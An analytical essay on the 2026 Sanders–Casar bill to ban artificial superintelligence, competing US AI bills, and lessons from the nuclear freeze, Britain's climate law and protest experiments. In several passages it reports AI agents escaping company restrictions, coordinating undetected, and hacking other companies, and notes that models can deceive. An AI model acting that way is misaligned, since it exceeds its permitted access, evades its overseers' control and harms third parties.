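Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. Axios described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

Sanders and Casar changed their bill's definition of superintelligence before they released the full text. Their early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Prosecutors could plausibly have argued that existing models qualified. The later text covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and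 jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Both versions also cover a system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. A separate pause would stop work on any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold that PauseAI uses. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took less than half that many, so companies could keep building models of roughly that size. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

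The condition for ending the pause is a weakness because it depends on whether the department has staff and rules, not on whether anyone has learned to control the technology. A president who wanted the pause to end could appoint people who would quickly write lenient rules. Opponents of AI could keep the pause in place by refusing to confirm the department's leaders.

Another provision could matter even more. According to Roll Call, Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, change their own functions, or help design biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Current models can already deceive people, so a strict ban on that ability would outlaw much of the existing industry. Stan, however, describes self-modification only as a warning sign for regulators to watch. It is unclear whether a court would read the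 provision as a ban on future technology or on products that hundreds of millions of people use.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), a term that usually means forced dissolution. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. It would also work with the State Department on international agreements, and the United States could use export controls against countries or companies that tried to build superintelligence.

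The bill has almost no chance of becoming law soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump, who could veto a ban, told the United Nations that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will expire, and Sanders and Casar would have to reintroduce it.

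Even some natural allies had reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but said a "more measured approach" was necessary. Casar said others, including people in the technology industry, objected to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. This is a reasonable worry, given how short Scher and colleagues think the American lead is. Sanders's answer was to negotiate with China, as Ronald Reagan had with the Soviet Union over nuclear weapons.

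### Who influenced Sanders?

Sanders had been moving towards this position for some time. *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now*, an earlier Guardian article of his that his office republished, warned that a superintelligent AI might replace humans in controlling the planet. On 25 March 2026 he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to stop the construction of AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. His office's announcement, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, called it "a reasonable pause to the development of AI to ensure the safety of humanity". The September bill also required a halt until rules existed, but applied it directly to the training of advanced models.

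Opposition to data centres therefore probably helped Sanders argue for a pause, because many voters were already fighting new construction near their homes. Cappelletti cites a poll in which 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier. But people who object to a data centre's water use or noise do not need a ban on superintelligence to resolve their complaints. Sanders added the ban, and nothing suggests that local opponents had asked for it.

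The best evidence of what prompted the ban is the announcement from Sanders's office, which focuses on recent incidents. In July, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents got onto the internet and coordinated to get around the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Anthropic and Meta had also acknowledged that their systems had hacked other companies. The announcement then quotes old promises by all three companies to stop or delay development if they could not make it safe. Politicians choose their public reasons carefully, so this does not rule out private influence. But the incidents were frightening and well documented, and Sanders had asked the companies in August to pause because of them.

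The warnings from company staff that made headlines can't have prompted the announcement, because Coxon spoke out a few days after it. Employees did strengthen the bill's launch by endorsing it, since a lawmaker who would dismiss a protester as uninformed will find it harder to dismiss someone who helps build the systems. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, were among those employees. Scholz said that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

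There is little evidence that ControlAI influenced the bill. The group had briefed more than 90 congressional offices before the bill appeared, and Sanders's may have been one of them, but there is no public record of this. The bill's permanent ban, warning signs and international goal resemble ControlAI's policies, but they also resemble the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, which the data centre bill appears to mention. At most, ControlAI was one of several groups that had made the idea of a ban familiar by September.

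Organised voters have an even weaker claim to credit for the bill. The October walkout came after it, and neither sponsor credited a campaign by constituents. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reported strong support a week after the bill was announced, but few respondents can have heard of it before the pollster described it.

Sanders has since done some of the campaigners' work himself. In mid-September he hosted an expert briefing for his colleagues and attended a conference on AI alongside Republicans, including Steve Bannon. A senator can gather other senators much more easily than ControlAI can. The evidence does not show that lobbying influenced Sanders, but if it did, his outreach may turn out to be its largest effect in Washington.

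### Bills that stop short of a halt

The main alternatives in Congress would regulate frontier AI without imposing a general halt. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published on 4 December 2026, compared three of them. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Common Dreams contrasted the Sanders–Casar bill with a fourth proposal, the bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, whose guidelines would be voluntary.

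| Proposal | Effect on development | Other main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Permanent ban on superintelligence and an immediate pause on advanced AI | New department, charters, up to 20 years in prison |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties |
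| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | No general halt | Approval before an advanced model is released |
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | No general halt | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No halt | Voluntary guidelines |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what campaigners want, because a government could use it to set a limit on capabilities low enough to stop development. It also has a Republican backer. But most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, and a government that did not want to slow the industry would never have to use this power.

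Schiff's approval rule applies to a model's release, so a company could still train a dangerous model and use it internally, for example to speed up its own AI research. The bill would therefore offer much less protection than a limit on training against the risk that AI will begin to improve itself inside a laboratory.

These weaker bills make ControlAI's choice harder. Its lobbyists could help strengthen a bill that might pass, or keep asking for a ban that would do more but currently has almost no chance. PauseAI's leaders say their supporters would help any serious safety policy, but members of Congress could vote for the weakest bill and tell worried constituents that they had dealt with the problem.

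AI companies are already helping to shape that choice. The professional association IAPP cites a report that OpenAI emailed congressional offices on 9 September, urging them to "act now to pass foundational AI safety legislation". Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, also called for global standards, even if they slowed progress in AI capabilities. The Associated Press asked what the companies might gain from such warnings in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). They would probably gain rules they find acceptable. That doesn't make the warnings insincere, but a company that accepts the danger and offers Congress a moderate bill is harder for ControlAI to oppose than one that denies the danger.

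### Supporting a halt when the other side has more money

American lawmakers also have to consider how much supporting a halt would hurt them in an election. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other technology investors launched Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation, with more than $100 million. A super PAC can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards. These are early commitments, not totals for the midterms, but they are already far larger than PauseAI's spending of about $200,000 a year.

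Majority support for a halt in AI development gives a candidate who backs one little protection from a hostile super PAC, since the super PAC's advertisements can be about something else. In California's 2024 Senate primary, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent about $10 million against Katie Porter on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. She lost, and might have lost anyway, but other politicians could see the risk of annoying the industry.

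November's elections were a poor test of whether voters would reward support for a halt. The sweeping Sanders–Casar bill was only six weeks old, and neither sponsor had much to fear from an industry advertising campaign. Sanders won a six-year term in 2024 and was not on the ballot, and Casar's part of Texas is safely Democratic.

Canadian lawmakers are even harder to unseat with campaign money. Federal law bans corporate donations to parties and candidates and caps outside groups' election advertising. Seven of the 16 named Canadian supporters of ControlAI's statement are senators, who are appointed rather than elected. Members of the House of Lords also made up a large share of its British supporters. ControlAI's method has therefore worked best with politicians who are hard to unseat this way, and few members of Congress are.

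A briefing cannot change this, but lobbyists can choose whom to approach. Members who are retiring, hold very safe seats or have just won a long term can speak first at less risk. Lobbyists could also ask members to sign a statement that stays private until, say, 50 of them have joined. At $10 million a race, $100 million would pay for attacks on only ten of the 50. Like the conditional pledge to march on Washington, the statement could fail if too few people signed.

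Constituents can offer legislators votes, which briefers cannot, and campaign spending is meant to win votes. Few people vote in most House primaries, so a thousand reliable voters in one district could matter in a close contest, while the same number scattered across the country would have almost no effect. PauseAI US would therefore probably do better to organise intensively in a few competitive districts than to visit as many offices as possible. Protests seem less useful for this purpose in cities like San Francisco, where many representatives hold safe seats.

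Because the industry is split, a legislator who supports licensing or testing might get money from the side that Anthropic funds. One who supports a halt can't count on that side's help, because a halt would require Anthropic, its best-known donor, to stop training its most advanced models.

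## The nuclear freeze and the UK Climate Change Act as earlier tests

The AI campaigns are too recent to show whether briefings or organised voters can bring about a halt, but the outcomes of two older campaigns that used both methods are known. In the early 1980s, the American nuclear freeze movement asked two rival powers to stop building nuclear weapons. It grew far larger than any AI protest, but no freeze followed. In 2005, the environmental group Friends of the Earth asked for a British law to cut carbon emissions, and Parliament passed one three and a half years later.

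### A demand simple enough for a ballot paper

American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. In December 1979, the defence researcher Randall Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop together, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. In April 1980, Forsberg's *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race* proposed that the two countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Each side would keep what it had, and reductions would come later.

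Forsberg and a fellow activist wrote a plan for the freeze campaign up to 1984. The campaign would win over peace groups, then large interest groups, then middle America, and only then enter elections. PauseAI's theory of change is close to this. The early stages worked better than the planners expected. In November 1980, the freeze won in 59 of the 62 western Massachusetts towns that voted on it. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, these wins included 30 of the 33 communities that voted for Ronald Reagan on the same day.

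On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration in the United States until then. That autumn, voters approved the nuclear freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot, and in nearly all the cities and counties that voted on it. About a third of the American electorate had the chance to vote on it. Polls in 1982 and 1983 put support at around 72%. Those polls measured support for the policy itself, whereas polls about AI mostly measure unease.

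The demand for a freeze was popular partly because it was simple. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, nobody produced an authoritative, detailed version of it. The lack of detail didn't hurt the freeze in referendums, but it made the proposal easy for Congress to rewrite.

### How Congress weakened it

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a non-binding freeze resolution in March 1982. It asked the American and Soviet governments only to decide "when and how" to achieve a freeze. That August, under heavy pressure from the White House, the House of Representatives rejected a freeze by 204 votes to 202 and adopted a rival version that called for a freeze only after both sides had reduced their weapons.

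The freeze movement claimed to have gained 20 to 30 seats in the November elections, and on 4 May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149. By then, opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory. One amendment would have ended any freeze that did not lead to reductions within a set time. The next day, Reagan called the resolution inconsistent but welcomed the amendments (Reagan Library, 1983).

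Within weeks, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new ten-warhead missile that a freeze would have forbidden. Maar concludes that many members supported the freeze only in words. In October, the Senate voted 58 to 40 to set the proposal aside.

In December 1983, the freeze campaign began asking Congress for a law that would cut off money for testing warheads and for testing and deploying new missiles, provided that the Soviet Union stopped too. Support in Congress shrank because members could no longer both back the freeze and vote for the MX missile. ControlAI should expect a similar drop in support in Britain, where far fewer lawmakers have backed a ban than have signed its mild statement.

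The movement also suffered when the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner in September 1983, which made Americans less willing to trust Moscow with an agreement. PauseAI hopes to use a triggering event to win a treaty, but a disaster that Americans blamed on a Chinese AI system could make a treaty with China harder to get. Reagan also claimed that foreign agents had helped to start the freeze campaign. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviet Union controlled it, but anyone who calls for a joint halt with a rival power is open to this accusation.

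The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan beat them easily. Press coverage had already declined, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older peace group.

### Did the movement change Reagan?

Reagan never negotiated a freeze, but in 1987 he and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated their medium-range missiles. A treaty to cut long-range weapons followed in 1991. Historians disagree about how much the movement contributed to these treaties.

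Wittner gives the freeze movement a great deal of credit. Some of Reagan's officials had talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. In April 1982, weeks after the freeze resolution reached Congress, Reagan began saying that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983, he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, he might propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Robert McFarlane, who became Reagan's national security adviser, later told Wittner that the administration had seen the movement as a threat to its weapons programme and possibly to Reagan's re-election. The White House memos that Maar found support this account. In one, McFarlane's predecessor suggested that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security challenge.

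Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace*, concludes more narrowly from similar memos that the White House cared about the freeze mainly as an electoral problem. Officials hoped to use the issue of abortion to separate religious supporters from the movement's secular leaders. In March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against missiles, which gave him his own answer to the fear of nuclear war. Peterson argues that Wittner overstates the movement's achievement, because it had lost its influence by Reagan's second term. Reagan had also favoured abolishing atomic weapons in 1945, when he was an actor, so he did not need the movement to give him the idea.

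Others deny the movement any credit. President George H. W. Bush claimed in 1992 that the government had ignored the "nuclear freeze crowd" and that military strength had worked. Wittner replies in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and other former Soviet leaders denied that American power had intimidated them.

The freeze movement clearly affected what officials said, since they discussed how to respond to it in their own memos. Its influence on the treaties is much harder to establish. If American protest had been the main cause, one would expect some agreement in 1982 or 1983, when it was strongest, but the breakthroughs came only after Gorbachev took power in March 1985. He said that his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar groups, which would mean the movement influenced the treaties indirectly, but he also had good reason to flatter Western peace campaigners.

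The memos also show how a government can respond to a popular demand without granting it. One White House aide argued that the administration had to adopt the "freeze language" to win over part of the movement. Andy Burnham's call for humans to keep control of AI may be a similar move. But the Reagan case suggests that softer language can matter later, if a willing partner appears on the other side.

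### What experts did in private

Professional arms controllers were divided over the freeze. Some thought it would take years to negotiate and would distract from SALT II, an arms treaty that the United States had signed with the Soviet Union but not ratified. Others shared these doubts but endorsed the freeze because it put pressure on Reagan to negotiate.

Private diplomacy did not work on its own either. In July 1982, a month after the New York rally, Paul Nitze, the chief American negotiator on medium-range missiles, worked out a compromise with his Soviet counterpart during a walk in the woods near Geneva. It would have let some missiles stay, and both governments rejected it. Nitze had the expertise the marchers lacked, but he had no political support for the deal, and the public could not press for it because they did not know about it.

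Scientists outside government had more success in Moscow. After Reagan announced his missile shield, a committee of Soviet scientists asked their American colleagues whether they still opposed such defences. The Federation of American Scientists replied that it did, and the two groups began to visit each other and discuss arms control (von Hippel, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*). *Gorbachev's unofficial arms-control advisers* (von Hippel, 2013) identifies the key people on the Soviet side as three physicists and a historian. They could talk to Gorbachev directly, but they also needed to know which proposals might work in Washington.

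Their clearest achievement concerned nuclear testing. The 1963 test ban left out underground tests because, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the Soviet Union would not accept the on-site inspections the United States wanted. In August 1985, Gorbachev stopped Soviet tests without waiting for the Americans. The next year, his adviser Evgeny Velikhov and Tom Cochran, a physicist at an American environmental group, arranged for American seismologists to check this from inside Kazakhstan. Edward Markey, who had sponsored the freeze resolution, held up their first seismogram in the House. According to a presentation from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, this monitoring ended the dispute over inspections and made the 1996 ban on all nuclear tests possible.

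Much of this history comes from people who took part in it. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, also argues that such networks influenced Soviet policy, although many observers consider their effect negligible. The monitoring did not quickly persuade the US government, which continued testing until 1992.

In the United States, the public movement started from a proposal by an expert, Forsberg, but it took off before these scientific exchanges began. By itself, it won a non-binding House resolution after three years. The scientists helped with verification, but they could not make Reagan stop testing, and they would have achieved little without a Soviet leader who wanted to listen. The first treaty came more than seven years after Forsberg's proposal, and it removed one class of missile without freezing any other weapons. The case gives some support to drafting detailed treaties before governments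 ask for them, as Scher and colleagues have done for AI, because a leader who suddenly wants an agreement will need one that inspectors can check.

### A climate law that began as two pages

The campaign for Britain's climate law began in late 2004, when two professional campaigners at Friends of the Earth, Bryony Worthington and Martyn Williams, came up with the idea in an office stairwell, according to Carter and Childs's *Friends of the Earth as a Policy Entrepreneur*. The government was likely to miss its target of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2010, and Worthington thought distant targets were a poor way to set policy. Friends of the Earth proposed a legal duty to cut emissions by 3% every year, and Williams wrote a two-page draft bill. Childs helped run the campaign, so the article is partly an insider's account of his own success.

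Friends of the Earth had previously campaigned for several private members' bills, with much less success. This time it wanted the government to introduce the bill. The weaker record of private members' bills is a useful warning for supporters of Alex Sobel's backbench proposal to ban superintelligence. The draft did not say how Britain should cut its emissions. It did not even reject nuclear power, so MPs who disagreed about nuclear power could still support it.

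In April 2005, three prominent MPs from the three main parties introduced the draft in Parliament. The public campaign, called the Big Ask, began on 25 May with the help of Thom Yorke, the singer of Radiohead. Supporters asked their MPs to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that commits nobody to a vote. Carter and Childs give figures for the campaign's progress:

| Date | People who had written to their MP | MPs who had signed | Government's response |
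|---|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | No figure | Over 200 | The environment secretary had rejected a new law |
| May 2006 | 100,000 | About 300 | Her successor, David Miliband, was not yet in favour |
| 1 September 2006 | No figure | 380 | No commitment |
| November 2006 | 130,000 | 412 | Bill announced |

About half of the MPs who signed did so within two months of the launch. Most of them were probably sympathetic already, and few can have received many postcards by then. The postcards mattered more for the MPs who signed later. Campaigners found that around 200 were usually enough to persuade an MP to sign, so local groups tried to spread them across the country. Getting 200 from each of the 646 constituencies would take about 130,000 postcards, which is how many people had written by November 2006. To match this, ControlAI's British supporters would have to send roughly 13 times as many emails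 as they had by May 2026, even if an email were as persuasive as a postcard.

lgonza estimates that around 200,000 people eventually wrote to their MPs. In the autumn of 2006, constituents also lobbied 620 of the 646 MPs in person. Friends of the Earth could organise this because it had around 200 local groups and 120 to 150 staff, and it put most of its other campaigns aside.

The coalition contributed less than its size suggests. More than 100 organisations joined Stop Climate Chaos, including development charities, churches and trade unions. It held an event where constituents lobbied 70 MPs, and it brought 25,000 people to Trafalgar Square on 4 November 2006. But its members disagreed about whether to support the Big Ask, and Friends of the Earth was protective of its own idea. The rally came three weeks after Miliband had promised legislation, so it cannot have prompted his promise.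 It may have helped to secure the bill's place in that month's Queen's Speech, in which the government sets out its plans for new laws.

### Why the government gave way

Competition between the parties best explains the timing. David Cameron became Conservative leader in December 2005 and used the environment to make his party look less nasty. Gordon Brown, the Labour chancellor, hoped to become prime minister and did not want Cameron to dominate the issue. Within weeks, he invited environmental groups to Downing Street and advised them to mobilise the public to make it easier for the government to act.

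Friends of the Earth also lobbied people close to Cameron. On 1 September 2006, he appeared with the group's director to call for a climate bill, and the Liberal Democrats backed it the same day. Miliband said privately that Labour could not be seen as the only party against the idea. Six weeks later, he announced that the government would legislate. The prospect of being outflanked by the Conservatives forced this decision after the signatures of 380 MPs had failed to do so.

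I doubt that either lobbying or postcards alone would have worked as quickly. Without the lobbyists, the public would have had no draft to support, and there would perhaps have been no approach to Cameron. The postcards gave Cameron more reason to think that a climate bill would win votes, and gave Labour more to fear from opposing one. Cameron might have attacked Labour's climate record in any case, but he might have used a different policy to do it.

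Miliband publicly acknowledged the group's role on the day of the Queen's Speech. No AI campaign has evidence this strong that it has influenced a government.

The government had taken 18 months to adopt the idea. It took two more years to pass the bill, and the campaign used that time to strengthen it. Worthington joined the government team that drafted the bill, while supporters kept writing to MPs. In June 2008, more than 80 Labour MPs called for a tougher version. The government raised the 2050 target from a 60% cut in emissions to 80% after its independent climate committee recommended the change. It never accepted binding annual targets, which Friends of the Earth had wanted from the start. MPs approved the bill by 463 votes to 3 in October 2008, and it became law the next month.

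The Big Ask suggests that an opposition leader who wanted to embarrass the government over AI could help ControlAI more than another hundred signatures would.

The UK's approach spread slowly to other countries. In 2008, Friends of the Earth groups in seven European countries began similar campaigns, and the British Foreign Office helped pay for seminars about the new law. Lobbying individual politicians worked less well where voters choose between party lists, and the financial crisis pushed climate change down the agenda. Hungary's government withdrew a draft bill just before the 2010 election. Austria, Denmark, Finland, Ireland and Sweden passed climate laws of varying strength between 2011 and 2017, though Carter and Childs do not claim that the campaigns caused them. ControlAI also hopes countries with national bans will persuade others to follow, and this precedent suggests that doing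 so could take many years.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The Climate Change Act applied only to the UK and did not ban any industry. It set long-term targets and left later governments to decide who would bear the cost. In July 2005, some energy companies joined environmental groups in asking for annual targets, because the companies wanted certainty before investing. An AI halt would immediately stop AI companies from training their most advanced models, so they have much more reason to fight it than energy companies had to fight the Act.

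A climate law can also tolerate some backsliding, because a later government can cut emissions more deeply. According to The Climate Coalition's *Defend the Climate Change Act*, the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch has promised to repeal the Act, even though her party voted overwhelmingly for it in 2008. If campaigners are right about superintelligence, however, a halt to AI development that lapsed for a few years might fail permanently.

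The nuclear freeze is closer to an AI halt than the Climate Change Act is, because it needed an agreement between rivals. But governments already controlled nuclear weapons and could stop making them by ordering their own forces and contractors to stop. Frontier AI is developed by private companies, which train it on chips that also run ordinary commercial services. AI campaigners have an easier task in one respect, because nobody has built superintelligence yet and a ban on it would not require any army to give up a weapon it relies on.

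A freeze is also harder to agree on when one rival thinks it is behind. The Soviet Union rejected a partial freeze in 1964 because the freeze would have kept it behind the United States. Reagan rejected a freeze in 1982 because he believed the Soviet Union was ahead. China could make the same objection to a pause that preserved an American lead in AI. It would have less reason to object to a ban on a technology that neither country has, unless the ban also kept Chinese companies behind in ordinary AI.

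Time is the biggest difference. At the Big Ask's pace, a government could promise a law within the two to three years that PauseAI expects to have, but probably could not pass one. The first nuclear treaty took more than twice as long and came after the freeze movement had faded. Nuclear arsenals kept growing while the campaigners waited, but later treaties could still reduce them. AI campaigners do not think they would get a second chance after someone built an uncontrollable superintelligence.

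## What experiments show about protest and lobbying

Historians still disagree about the effects of the nuclear freeze movement because they can't observe how the 1980s would have gone without it. In an experiment, chance decides which lawmakers receive an email or which towns have a dry day for a rally, so any later difference between the two groups probably comes from the email or the rally. Most of these studies concern familiar causes and ordinary bills, usually in the United States, so their results need some adjustment before they apply to an AI halt.

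### Messages about AI

*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports a field experiment in which researchers and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices about AI in late 2021. Some offices received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others received expert information, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers recorded whether anyone clicked a link or signed up for a webinar.

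Stories raised engagement by 30% over the control group, according to an extract on The Living Library, and did about as well as expert information. LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) reports that economic competition and ethical harm interested legislators about equally, whatever their party. These findings give ControlAI some reason to begin a briefing with an incident, such as the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. But the 30% is a relative increase, so if 10 offices in 100 would have clicked anyway, a story would bring in three more, and clicking is a much smaller commitment than signing. The emails also went out a year before ChatGPT and did not mention a halt.

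Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran a survey experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. They concluded that politicising AI makes the issue less able to mobilise people. That supports PauseAI's refusal to side with any party, and it suggests a drawback to having Bernie Sanders lead the American campaign for a ban. However, the researchers were mainly interested in jobs and the economy, and people might react differently to a warning about extinction.

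The most recent test of campaign messages is also the least rigorous. In July and August 2026 the consultancy Engagious played messages about AI risk to focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story appealed to all four groups. It began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then covered the Hugging Face incident before raising a future catastrophe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) also argues for putting nearer harms first.

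Joseph Miller's idea of unemployment as a stepping stone towards concern about extinction fits this well. ControlAI talks only about extinction, but it talks to politicians, who may respond differently from focus groups. The dial tests also measured support for "safety guardrails", which most people would accept more easily than a halt. And liking a message doesn't reliably predict whether someone will write to an MP about it.

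### Rain and the Tea Party

Protests are harder to study than emails because researchers cannot choose at random where people march. A town with a large rally probably agreed with the marchers already, so the rally may not have affected its later votes. Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013), in *Do Political Protests Matter?*, used the weather to address this problem. On 15 April 2009 the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held rallies across the United States. Rain kept people at home in some places. If two counties have the same chance of rain in April, it is mostly luck which one gets rain on a particular day.

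A made-up example shows the arithmetic. Take 200 similar counties with the same chance of rain, and suppose it rains on half of them.

| | 100 dry counties | 100 rainy counties |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of protesters | 600 | 400 |
| Average Republican votes the next year | 30,300 | 30,000 |

The dry counties have 200 more protesters and 300 more Republican votes than the rainy ones, or 1.5 more votes per additional protester. Because chance decided which counties stayed dry, the extra protesters are the most likely cause of the extra votes. Directly comparing counties with large and small rallies would give a higher figure, since conservatism made some of the rallies large and would also have added Republican votes.

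Madestam and colleagues found that good weather on the day of the Tea Party protests led to a stronger local movement, more public support for Tea Party positions and more Republican votes in 2010. They estimated that each additional protester added well over one Republican vote, and an earlier draft quoted by The American Prospect gave a figure of 7 to 14. Members of Congress also voted more conservatively after large protests in their districts.

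The method fails if the weather affected the election in any way other than through protest attendance. Rain also falls on whole regions at once, so hundreds of counties may amount to only a few dozen independent cases. The estimate comes from people whose attendance depended on the weather, so it may not hold for committed protesters who turn up regardless, and they make up most of a small protest.

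Even the draft's high figures would not make PauseAI's rallies an electoral threat. The thousand people who marched in London in November would bring 7,000 to 14,000 votes, or between 11 and 22 in each British constituency. The Tea Party's new supporters could also vote for a major party that wanted their votes, which British supporters of an AI halt cannot do. The finding about local organisation is more useful to PauseAI, since it suggests that a well-attended first rally helps later campaigns.

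In *Agenda Seeding*, Wasow (2020) compared counties near nonviolent Black protests in the 1960s with similar counties elsewhere, and found that the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5% near the protests. Nonviolent protest also brought more favourable news coverage, especially when police or vigilantes attacked the marchers. Violence by protesters shifted coverage towards law and order. In 1968 the violence probably moved between 1.5 and 7.9% of white voters towards the Republicans, perhaps enough to decide the election.

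The estimate for nonviolent protest is less certain because activists chose where to march and may have picked places that were already changing. Wasow could use rainfall to estimate the effect of the April 1968 riots, but the resulting range, 1.5 to 7.9%, is wide. The political scientist Ryan Enos warned in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that racial politics has changed since then and that the riots of the 1960s were far more destructive than recent unrest. In Wasow's data, peaceful marches were so effective because attacks on the marchers shocked newspaper readers. StopAI's blockade was unlikely to shock readers as much, since the San Francisco police offered the protesters a spot on the pavement.

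### Support for radicals and support for moderates

Findings on disruptive protest seem to conflict. In *The activist's dilemma*, Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff (2020) report six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to Donald Trump and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked a highway or vandalised property than when they protested more mildly. Feinberg and colleagues attributed this to moral disapproval, which made people feel less connected to the activists.

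Two years later, two of the same researchers found a benefit from radical tactics. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) ran two online experiments on the animal rights and climate movements, with 2,772 participants in total. People supported a moderate group more when the same movement also had a radical one, which made the moderates look more reasonable by comparison. This positive radical flank effect came from radical tactics, such as property destruction or violence, and not from radical demands.

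Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They surveyed 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil's week-long campaign to block the M25 motorway in November 2022. Within about two weeks, people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth and support it more. But the study had no comparison group that had missed the protests, because everyone in the country could see the news, and something else may have raised both awareness and support.

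These findings are consistent because the researchers asked about different groups. Support for a moderate organisation might rise from 30% to 33% after a blockade, while support for a radical one falls from 15% to 10%. Researchers who asked about the radicals would then report that disruption backfires, and those who asked about the moderates would report that it helps. Neither result would show how many people want the policy that both organisations are campaigning for.

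In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) measured support for both moderate and radical protest groups. In their first experiment, 485 people read an invented news article about a protest over sustainable catering at a British university, and the radical flank raised support for the moderates. In the second, 455 people read about protests against fracking in the United States, and the radical flank lowered support for the radicals. The effect was strongest among people who already sympathised with the cause.

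James Ozden, who worked with Ostarek on the motorway study, has a good objection to experiments of this kind. In his critique, *Feinberg et al., 2020*, he points out that every participant reads about the protest, whereas in real life far more people hear about a blockade than about a quiet march. A blockade could therefore do less good per reader but more good overall. This is possible only if reading about a blockade helps the cause, because if it puts people off, wider coverage does more damage.

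For *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt's team collected every mainstream British news article on disruptive environmental protests over two years. They chose 100 at random, favouring the most widely read, and showed them to a fairly representative sample of adults. In the preliminary results, the effects on environmental attitudes were mixed but mostly positive. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (2026), which combines surveys with an analysis of news coverage, finds that Just Stop Oil did not turn the public or policymakers against cutting emissions to net zero. The group's effect on support for the climate movement was less clear.

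On this evidence, StopAI is unlikely to help PauseAI much. When Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, Friends of the Earth was already well known, so people annoyed by the protest could support Friends of the Earth instead. Few people have heard of PauseAI, and fewer know how it differs from StopAI. StopAI's demand to destroy existing models is radical, but Simpson and colleagues found no benefit from radical demands alone, and sitting outside a closed office is much milder than the tactics they tested.

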